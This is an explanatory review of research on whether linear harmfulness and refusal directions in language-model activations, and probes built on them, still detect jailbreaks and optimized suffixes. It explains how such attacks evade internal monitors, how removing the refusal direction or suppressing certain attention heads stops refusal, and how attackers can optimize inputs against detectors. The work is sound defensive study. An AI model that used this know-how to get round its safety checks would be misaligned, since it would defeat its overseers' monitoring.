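# Do linear safety representations hold up on adversarially optimized inputs?

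## How a safety direction is found and tested

A linear safety representation is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, or refusals from compliant answers, along a single direction. A chat model turns text into long lists of numbers before it replies. The lists for harmful requests tend to lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the lists for harmless requests on the other. A detector that reads these numbers needs very little extra computation because the model already produces them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google has put such detectors into its Gemini models.

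Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but some inputs, called jailbreaks, get a model to comply anyway. A detector built on a safety direction could catch these inputs if their activations still fall on the harmful side of the boundary. They may not, because the attacker chooses the input, which determines the activations, and researchers often fit the direction only to undisguised requests.

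### Activations, layers and token positions

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. In the smallest model that Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, the vector holds 896 numbers and passes through 24 layers. At each layer an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, a second component (the MLP) transforms the result, and the model adds both outputs to the vector it already had:

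new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, also called a hidden state.

A single prompt yields an activation for every token at every layer, and a researcher has to choose which of them to read. Chat models wrap each request in a template, so a few formatting tokens follow the user's last word. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. At the end of the instruction, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, while at the end of the prompt they cluster by whether the model will refuse.

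Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to the final token and another to the largest values anywhere in the prompt, at the same layer of the same models. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, where 90 would mean they had nothing in common. Removing the final-token direction from the activations barely changed detection by the other method. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that the direction for self-harm content rotates substantially between early and late layers. Two papers that refer to "the harm direction" may therefore be measuring different things, because each direction is specific to the layer and position where it is read.

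### Two ways of finding a direction

The simpler method is the difference in means. A researcher runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of benign ones through the model, records the activation at the chosen layer and position, averages each set and subtracts:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(benign)

The result, r, is the vector from the mean benign activation to the mean harmful activation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which identified the refusal direction, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a candidate vector for each combination of layer and template token after the instruction, then picked the one that best switched refusals off when removed and on when added. Llorente-Saguer used the same subtraction with 100 prompts per class, but picked the layer at which the vector best separated new harmful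 prompts from new benign ones. These different selection rules make the first vector a refusal direction and the second a harmfulness direction.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts in a matched pair share. Harmful and benign prompts from unrelated collections are not paired, so every systematic difference between the collections ends up in r, including differences unrelated to harmfulness.

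The other method trains a small classifier, called a probe. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to study what individual layers of a neural network contain. A logistic probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for harmful examples and near 0 for benign ones. The weights w are a direction in activation space. Some probes read one token, while the basic linear probe in Kramár and colleagues' experiments computes w·h for every token and averages the results over the prompt.

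The difference in means and a logistic probe often give similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them on compassion and honesty using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.98 to 0.99 for compassion, but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more. The difference in means depends only on the centre of each class, while a logistic probe can tilt its boundary to account for overlapping examples. The choice of method therefore matters most when the classes are hard to tell apart, as they are when inputs are well disguised.

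### A worked example

As an example with invented figures, suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. The harmful training prompts average (5, 4) and the benign ones average (1, 1), so their difference is r = (4, 3). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6). A prompt's score is then 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the benign average scores 1.4, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 3.9.

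| Prompt | Activation | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign A | (1, 2) | 2.0 | no |
| Benign B | (2, 1) | 2.2 | no |
| Harmful C | (5, 3) | 5.8 | yes |
| Harmful D | (4, 5) | 6.2 | yes |

Suppose someone rewrites prompt C, and its activation moves three units to the left, to (2, 3). Its score drops to 3.4, so the detector misses it. A logistic probe with w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −3.9 would also miss it, because p would fall from 0.87 to 0.38.

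Whether an attack evades the detector depends on the direction of the shift in activations as well as its size. If the rewriting had moved C to (2, 7), a shift of five units, the score would have stayed at exactly 5.8, because that shift is perpendicular to r. An attack can therefore succeed with a small change to the activations, while a much larger change may not affect the score at all.

### How a detector with a high score can miss most attacks

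Papers usually summarize a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC involves no threshold. It averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including those too high for practical use.

A working detector needs a threshold, so the relevant measure is recall at a fixed false positive rate, meaning the share of harmful prompts the detector catches when its threshold flags only, say, 1% of benign ones. The false positive rate has to be low because most traffic is harmless. A service that receives a million benign prompts a day would have 10,000 false alarms a day at a 1% rate and 50,000 at 5%.

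Suppose a test set has 1,000 benign prompts and 100 attacks. Of the benign prompts, 950 score below every attack, while the other 50, perhaps questions about computer security or chemistry, score above 80 of the attacks and below the remaining 20. The AUROC is high, at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96, but a threshold that flags only ten benign prompts catches only 20 of the 100 attacks. Catching the other 80 requires a threshold below the scores of all 50, which raises the false positive rate to 5%.

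Real detectors behave much like this. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested several detectors that read model internals on twelve families of published jailbreaks. A linear probe on Llama-2 had a mean AUROC of 0.950 across the families, but its mean recall was 0.705 at a 5% false positive rate and 0.363 at 1%. No internal detector on any of the four models tested averaged more than 0.416 recall at 1%. The cliff in the invented example also appeared with MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts. It caught 11.4% of one suffix attack when it flagged 5.4% of benign traffic, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%.

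Llorente-Saguer found the same problem with ShieldGemma, a separate nine-billion-parameter safety classifier, not an activation detector. On plain requests without any jailbreak, it reached an AUROC of 0.939 but a recall of only 0.304 at a 1% false-positive rate. Results were worst against hard negatives, which are benign prompts that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic. AUROC alone is therefore not enough to show whether a detector is usable.

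### Four questions that come apart

"Does the direction survive the attack?" bundles together four questions, and the same experiment can answer yes to one and no to another:

- Is the harmful content still represented in the activations?
- Does the same direction still read it?
- Does the old threshold still work?
- Does the model act on it?

A researcher can fit a new probe to attacked prompts to see whether the content is still represented well enough to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. Checking whether the old direction still works requires keeping it fixed and looking at how it ranks the prompts. In the two-number example, suppose an attack moves harmful prompts to (−1, 5). They now score 2.2 along r, the same as Benign B, so r can't be used to distinguish them from it. The second number alone would still separate the two groups, since it is 5 for the harmful prompts and at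 most 2 for the benign ones.

Llorente-Saguer found a case where training, rather than an attack, changed the direction that represented the information. A direction fitted to the base version of Gemma-3 transferred badly to the instruction-tuned version, with recall of 0.175 at a 1% false positive rate. Fitting a new direction to the instruction-tuned version raised recall to 0.751, which shows that the information was still present. Refitting can therefore help a defender, but it requires labelled examples of the new condition, which the defender is unlikely to have before an attack.

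A threshold can fail even when the probe still ranks harmful prompts above benign ones. Suppose a role-play wrapper lowers the score of every prompt in the example by three units. The harmful prompts now score 3.4 and 3.8, and the benign ones −0.4 and −0.2. The ranking is still perfect, but the threshold of 3.9 catches neither harmful prompt. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, the threshold instead flagged too many benign prompts. They set the Llama-2 probe's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of benign instructions, and it then flagged 19.8% of benign prompts from real users. It also caught 95.4% of attacks, but resetting the threshold on real traffic reduced that to the 70.5% reported above.

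Often the ranking weakens and the old threshold stops fitting at the same time. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a harmfulness score based on attention patterns on ordinary prompts and then on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850. At the old threshold, F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.925 to 0.559. The best possible threshold would have raised F1 only to 0.678, so re-tuning recovers part of the loss and the weaker ranking accounts for the rest.

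A model can have a harmfulness signal and still comply with the request. Zhao and colleagues found that harmful instructions that models accepted still clustered, at the last token of the instruction, with the harmful requests that the models refused. *HARC* (2026) compared three attacks and found that one lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, one lowered the harmfulness signal while refusal stayed active, and one lowered both.

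Luo and colleagues generated replies from Llama-3.1-8B to check which attacks worked. Of 100 harmful requests in jailbreak wrappers, 27 succeeded. The successful attacks tended to score as less harmful than the failed ones, with a random success outscoring a random failure only 22% of the time. A filter set to a nominal 5% false positive rate stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. With 27 successes, these figures are imprecise, but the confidence interval for the 22% figure lies entirely below the 50% expected by chance. A detector's recall on jailbreak prompts can therefore overstate the harm it prevents, since many of the prompts it catches would have failed anyway.

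### The attacks

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's own user. Most of the research concerns six families:

- An optimized suffix is a string that an automated search finds and the attacker appends to a request so that the model complies. It often looks like gibberish.
- A template attack places the request inside role play, a fictional frame or some other fixed wording.
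- Encoded and disguised text hides the request in a cipher, in program code or in altered spelling.
- Attacks in other languages translate the request, usually out of English, where safety training tends to be thinner.
- A many-shot prompt puts a long run of example exchanges before the request, in all of which an assistant complies. According to *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), success grows with the number of examples.
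- Inputs optimized against the detector come from a search that tries to lower the detector's score, usually while still getting the model to comply.

Results for one family of jailbreaks are a poor guide to results for another. *TERM* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 with no added defence withstood 60% of optimized-suffix prompts, 22% of multilingual ones and none of those written in cipher. An average over "jailbreaks" therefore depends mostly on which families the researchers included.

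### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses attacks made without regard to the detector, usually from a published collection. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and tries to defeat it. The attacker may have white-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal states, or black-box access, which allows only queries.

Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, can succeed far more often than static ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time with adaptive attacks. Those defences use varied techniques, so the result casts doubt on test methods more than on linear probes. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found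 a smaller gap for prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. Average attack success on one model rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacks became adaptive. Tehabsim and colleagues' low recall figures come from static tests, which are easier for a defence to pass.

### Why separation on ordinary prompts is weak evidence

A direction fitted to harmful and harmless prompts captures whatever distinguishes the two sets, and harm may be only part of that. In the raw data that Llorente-Saguer used, the harmful prompts ended in a full stop and the benign ones usually did not. A classifier using only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99, higher than most published harm detectors. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting anything. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar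 problem. In its data, 84% of harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of harmless ones, and in 71 training runs the final token explained where prompts fell along the supposed harm direction. A detector that relies on such cues can perform very well on ordinary prompts, but an attacker can change the cues without changing the request.

Even a direction that tracks harm has been tested only on prompts like those in the test set. Ordinary prompts vary in topic and phrasing, but not in the ways a suffix search or a page of role play would change them, so good performance on them doesn't show that the direction works on adversarial prompts. Attackers also discard the prompts that fail and reuse the ones that work, so a detector with good average performance can still have a weak spot that every later attack exploits.

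Adding examples of a missed attack to the data used to build a detector can raise recall on that attack, but it can also lower recall on others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts in the format of a suffix attack it had been missing. On Llama-3, recall on that attack rose from 0.002 to 1.000, while mean recall on the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on the target attack and reduced mean recall on the others from 0.472 to 0.095.

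Kramár and colleagues offer the most direct comparison, because they tested the same harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. Their linear probe, averaged over all tokens, missed 13.69% of short cyberattack requests in their original form and 70.48% after a list of known jailbreaks was applied. A linear probe trained in the same way but scored by its highest running average over the tokens missed only 2.95% of the jailbroken requests, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

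## What harmfulness probes learn from ordinary prompts

A probe that separates plain harmful requests from plain harmless ones could be responding to what the user is asking for, or to vocabulary and sentence patterns that the harmful prompts in its training data happen to share. A high score on ordinary prompts doesn't show which, because wording and intent usually go together in those prompts.

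The general name for relying on incidental cues, such as the full stops in Llorente-Saguer's raw data, is shortcut learning.

### Word counts do almost as well

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared probes with naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that they trained on counts of words and short word sequences (n-grams) instead of a language model's activations. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of benign prompts, using the last token's activation at the final layer of a Gemma, Llama or Qwen model. On held-out prompts from the same two collections, the probes' accuracy always exceeded 98%. Naive Bayes' accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and exceeded 95% for most pairs of collections.

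This shows that the test is easy, but not that the probes count words, since two classifiers can reach the same score using different features. Testing on new collections is more informative. One Llama-3.1-8B probe had an accuracy of 99.5% on its own collections, but it recognized only 41.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench, two standard test sets used here without jailbreaks. With different harmful training prompts, the figures were 15.2% and 7.5%. The corresponding probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama did even worse, recognizing 0.4% of the AdvBench requests.

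These accuracies depend on a fixed threshold, so part of the collapse may come from the threshold rather than the ranking. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to AdvBench and Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and those directions ranked HarmBench prompts above Alpaca prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.961. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much ranking worsens on unseen datasets, using 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and benign text. A Llama probe's AUROC was 0.996 when its test prompts came from the training datasets and 0.912 when Fomin held out one dataset at a time. The loss ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models. The probes therefore generalize partly to new datasets, but less than the usual test on prompts from the training datasets suggests.

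Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could predict the label of a prompt in those datasets by recognizing the dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features that Fomin extracted from the activations got their weight from particular datasets. But *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) notes that the earlier work did not find that these features caused the gap, so some of the loss remains unexplained.

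### Harmless requests in harmful wording

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while preserving its grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe that tracked intent would classify the new prompts as benign. The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase these harmless prompts. The table shows accuracy for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

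| Model | Original test prompts | Harmless versions | Harmless versions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama probe flagged about 80% of harmless prompts as harmful, but only 4% after GPT-4o changed their sentence patterns while keeping the meaning the same. Vocabulary also mattered. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless half of XSTest, which contains innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

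These experiments are good evidence that the probes learn a shortcut. But Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the harmless versions, so they measured false alarms and not how many *harmful* requests a paraphrase would hide, which is what matters for an attack. They also argue that the models themselves understand harmfulness, because the same models classified at least 96.5% of harmful prompts correctly when asked directly. That test used the original datasets, on which n-gram classifiers also do well, and it would have been more convincing on the harmless versions.

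*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) offers a harder test of whether probes use more than wording. It uses 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form, where one asks for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. Schwarz fitted difference-in-means directions to AdvBench and Alpaca on five models, and fitted text-only classifiers to the same data.

On broad test data, the activation scores had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 and the text classifiers 0.976 to 0.987. On the matched pairs, the activation scores fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, and the text classifiers to between 0.535 and 0.567, close to chance. The activations therefore contained information about the requested action that the text classifiers had not learned from the same training prompts. That information was not enough for a usable filter, because at the original thresholds the directions caught 94% to 100%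 of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

The same directions blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, far below the rates Wang and colleagues found. The studies used different layers, token positions, classifiers and thresholds, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible. Still, a good result on XSTest doesn't guarantee a good result on other harmless prompts about dangerous subjects.

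Better training data can remove much of the problem. When Schwarz trained probes on the matched pairs, AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. Word-based classifiers trained on the pairs also reached about 0.95, so even careful matching left telling differences in wording. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found much the same for prompt-injection detection. A classifier given only text lengths and the position in the conversation detected injections with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Probes trained in the standard way flagged a median of 80% of the same conversations with the injection removed. Adding such harmless conversations to the training data, along with harmless text formatted like an injection, cut this to 17%.

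Kale and Vishwanath's retraining removed one shortcut but did not ensure that the probe would recognize every new form of the attack. In applications absent from the training data, the retrained probe kept its low false-alarm rate, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of injections written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

Changing where the probe reads the activation can also help. David and Fomin appended an instruction asking the model to classify the user's message, then read the activation at the end of that instruction. This raised mean AUROC by up to about four points on datasets absent from training. On two of the three models, the method ranked prompts as well with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign". A probe can therefore perform poorly because it reads the activation at a poor position or because the model lacks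 the information. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe tracks true harmfulness.

### Carrying a probe to a successor model

If a probe depended on accidental details of one model's activations, further training of that model should break it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this on four base models, which are trained to predict text but not to chat. Each had two successors: its developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation, which here means further training on reasoning written by a stronger model. Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model and applied it unchanged to both successors.

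The training data was all of XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share alarming words. Each test used prompt types absent from training. The base-model probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728, a difference that keyword matching can't account for.

In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the transferred probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A simple model shows why rotation need not do much damage. Suppose safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread. A probe at an angle θ to the line between their centres keeps this share of the separation:

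separation kept = cos θ

After a 35-degree rotation, a probe would keep 82% of its separation, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.89. The probes did better on the distilled models, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. Part of the rotation may have been perpendicular to the probe's weights, which would not reduce the separation. Directions that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as prompt length, rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

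The result is encouraging for reusing probes, but it doesn't establish what they detect. A representation of alarming language could persist through further training just as well as a representation of intent. Results on Tsatsos's second test set suggest that the probes detect some of both. The set came from OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.640 on these prompts.

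| Base model | Probe AUROC | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but on OR-Bench it was only 0.03 for Llama, though still 0.20 for the largest Qwen model. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so a test that used Alpaca as its benign set would have missed the false alarms. Thresholds also transferred badly. A threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

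### One harmfulness direction or many

So far, "the harmfulness direction" has meant a single direction for all harmful requests, which range from racial abuse to investment fraud. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 subcategories of harm, using ten prompts from each and Alpaca prompts as the safe examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data.

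Shah and colleagues estimated how many distinct directions the 55 probes contained by stacking their weight vectors into a matrix and computing its singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of those directions that accounts for 95% of the sum of the squared singular values. It was one at every layer except the second-to-last, whereas 55 unrelated vectors of equal length would have an effective rank of 53.

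The apparently strong evidence for a single harmfulness direction could instead come from the choice of baseline. All 55 probes used Alpaca as the safe baseline, so any general difference between Alpaca and the harm dataset would appear in all of them. The harm dataset even includes tax planning, under tailored financial advice, which has no obvious connection to racial hatred beyond being in the same dataset. The words that scored highest for racial hatred included "terrorism", but also "quantify" and "better". Average accuracy fell to 65% on new data.

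The shared direction had some influence on behaviour. When Shah and colleagues steered Llama's activations along it, the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, fell from 94% to 50%. On Qwen2, the success rate stayed at 100%.

A rank of one also doesn't mean that the activations contain only one useful direction. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy averaged 87%. Llorente-Saguer found less redundancy with a different way of reading activations. After the direction fitted to the largest values in each prompt was removed, a new direction reached an AUROC of only 0.598.

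Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, avoided the Alpaca problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a closely matched harmless one. They computed a direction v for each of 11 broad categories and a general direction g, of length one, from all the categories together. Subtracting the general part left a category residual:

residual = v − (v·g)g

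They then added each residual to a model's activations for harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for hate and violence and for adult content made it answer yes much more often in all three models tested. Several others had little effect. Harmfulness does seem to have a shared component, but for some categories a detector that measures only that component misses information the model can use.

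### What each reading predicts under attack

If a probe responds to wording, it should fail when ciphers or translation remove the familiar words, or when role play replaces the familiar sentence pattern. It should also flag harmless requests that borrow the vocabulary or format of an attack. If the probe responds to intent, it should still score harmful requests above harmless ones in the same disguise, provided the model has interpreted the request by the layer and token where the probe is applied. If a jailbreak produces useful harmful help, that is evidence that the model interpreted the request somewhere.

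In experiments on ordinary prompts, most harmfulness probes detect more than keywords, but much of what they detect is whether a request sounds dangerous or concerns a dangerous subject. Such a probe might work on paraphrased requests, and even on translated ones if the model represents a word and its translation similarly, but still fail to distinguish an attack from a legitimate question on the same topic. A high detection rate on disguised attacks is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects harmful intent unless the test also includes harmless requests in the same template or language.

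Optimized suffixes need a different explanation because they leave the words of the original request in place. To defeat a probe that relies on those words, a suffix must shift the activations at the token the probe reads or, if the probe averages over tokens, dilute the score. Inputs optimized against the detector could in principle defeat either kind of probe.

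## Optimized suffixes and the refusal direction

Adding an optimized suffix can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, even though the request itself is unchanged. Most research on why this happens has tracked the refusal direction, because it is closely tied to what the model does next. Far fewer experiments have tracked a harmfulness direction on the same prompts, although a detector needs that measurement.

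### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their evidence came from removing the direction and adding it. If r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, removal changes each activation x to

x′ = x − (x·r̂)r̂

which leaves no component along r̂. In the earlier two-number example, where r̂ is (0.8, 0.6), harmful prompt C would move from (5, 3) to (0.36, −0.48), which scores zero. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token. The models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and without the direction they largely stopped refusing.

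Adding the direction r to the activations at one layer had the opposite effect, making the models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca. For example, Gemma 7B refused to describe the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

These interventions show that the direction causes refusal, but not that it is the only cause. With the direction removed, Llama-2 models complied with 61% to 80% of HarmBench requests without their default system prompt, but only 4% to 23% with it. That prompt includes explicit safety guidelines. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction suppressed refusal in the smaller of the newer Qwen3 models but not in those with eight billion parameters or more, whichever method the researchers used to find the direction. Size alone can't explain this, since removing one direction was enough to suppress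 refusal in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 that Arditi and colleagues tested. A score based on one direction may therefore capture only part of what makes a recent model refuse.

The "refusal direction" is also named for its effect, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger". If it does, an attack that lowers activation along it would keep the model from detecting the harm. If it represents only the decision to refuse, the model might still represent the harm elsewhere.

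### One suffix on a small Qwen model

Arditi and colleagues found a suffix that reliably got Qwen 1.8B Chat to comply, then tested how it affected the refusal direction. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused and ran each three times: alone, with the optimized suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controlled for the effect of adding any gibberish. They also ran 128 harmless instructions for comparison.

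The cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token was very high for harmful instructions without a suffix, and it stayed high with the random suffix. With the optimized suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless instructions. A detector that read this direction at the last token would therefore have had little basis for distinguishing the attacks from harmless requests.

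Cosine similarity can fall for two reasons, because it divides the component along the direction by the length of the whole activation:

cosine similarity = (x·r̂) / |x|

Suppose an activation x has a component of 5 along the refusal direction r̂ and nothing in any other direction, so its cosine similarity with r̂ is 1. If a suffix adds 12 units perpendicular to r̂, the length of x becomes 13 and the similarity falls to 5/13, or 0.38. The refusal component x·r̂ is still 5, so a probe that computes it would give the same output.

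The attention heads provide evidence that the component itself shrank. Each attention layer contains many heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Arditi and colleagues projected each head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions with no suffix. The optimized suffix greatly reduced these heads' contributions, but the random suffix did not.

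On a plain request, those heads attended mainly to the instruction and normally turned its harmful content into a refusal. The optimized suffix also shifted their attention mostly to itself, although the harmful content was still in the prompt.

Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one small model, which they list among the limitations. Another suffix could work differently, and a larger model might have other heads that keep attending to the instruction.

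### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) addressed much of that limitation in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They generated 100 suffixes for each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests on four models, the largest of which has 13 billion parameters. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. They wanted to know why some of these transfers succeed and others fail.

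The study measures three quantities. The starting alignment is the request's score along the refusal direction before any suffix is added. The push is how far the suffix lowers that score. The orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions combined. Prompt C in the two-number example, which moves from (5, 3) to (2, 3), has a starting alignment of 5.8, a push of 2.4 and an orthogonal shift of 1.8.

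The table shows results from a regression that includes all three quantities. Each figure is the change in the log-odds of success when that quantity increases by one standard deviation. A positive figure means that success becomes more likely.

| Model | Starting alignment | Push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
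| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |

Push is the only quantity with a large effect in the same direction on every model. With the other quantities at their averages, increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on Llama-3.2 and about 37 on Llama-2. Ball and colleagues also compared the three most and three least successful suffixes on each model. The most successful suffixes strongly reduced the similarity to the refusal direction, while the least successful barely changed it. Arditi and colleagues' result therefore holds for more than one suffix.

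Starting alignment is harder to interpret. On its own it predicted success only for Vicuna, but it became significant for Qwen and Llama-2 as well once the regression included push. Simple arithmetic suggests why:

score with suffix = starting alignment − push

A request that starts further along the refusal direction needs a larger push from the suffix to reach the same final score. Comparing requests without accounting for the size of the push can hide this.

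The orthogonal shift has no consistent effect. Considered alone, it was associated with more attack success on all four models, but in the joint regression its coefficient was negative for two of them. Suffixes that push hard probably also move the activation far in other directions, so some of the orthogonal shift's apparent effect is likely due to push.

These are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also tested the cause more directly. They changed the search on Llama-3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. This raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% in the best case, but the strongest versions of the change lowered it. Push seems to contribute to success without being sufficient for it. Llama-3.2 is also the model on which the three quantities explained the least variance, 19% compared with 50% to 69% on the others.

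Attackers keep the suffixes that work, and these are the ones that push furthest from refusal. A detector based on the refusal direction will therefore do worse on successful attacks than on suffix attacks in general, even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who does know can also optimize the suffix against it.

### Heads that stay active and features that don't

Parts of the model could continue to respond even when the total score at the last token is low. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for such parts in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used several kinds of jailbreak, including optimized suffixes, and kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but complied with the attack. Of about 10,000 attempts, 378 qualified on Llama-2 and 176 on Llama-3.

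Tracing the refusal direction back from the middle layers showed how much each attention head contributed to it. Some heads, mostly in early layers, responded to plain harmful requests but stopped responding under attack. Others, in the middle layers, stayed active or became more active. Artificially suppressing eight of the early heads made the model comply with over 95% of the requests it normally refused, up from 0%. An attack can therefore succeed without erasing the whole refusal signal.

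This could be consistent with the near-total suppression in Qwen 1.8B, because the two studies selected heads differently. Arditi and colleagues chose the heads that contributed most on plain requests, so they would have missed any that became important only under attack. Yin and colleagues also pooled suffixes with other jailbreaks, so their result may not hold for suffixes alone.

It's also unclear whether the persistent heads detect the harmful request or react to the attack's unusual wording. Their response was even stronger on the tokens of the attack template than on the rest of the prompt. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would help distinguish the two explanations. The difference may matter little in practice for gibberish suffixes, since few legitimate users write them, but a detector that reacts to the wording of role play would flag a lot of fiction.

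Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate harm from refusal at a finer scale. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned vectors, called features:

activation ≈ strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + …

It has many thousands of features, but only a few have a strength above zero on any one token. Each feature tends to respond to a recognizable idea, such as violence or caution.

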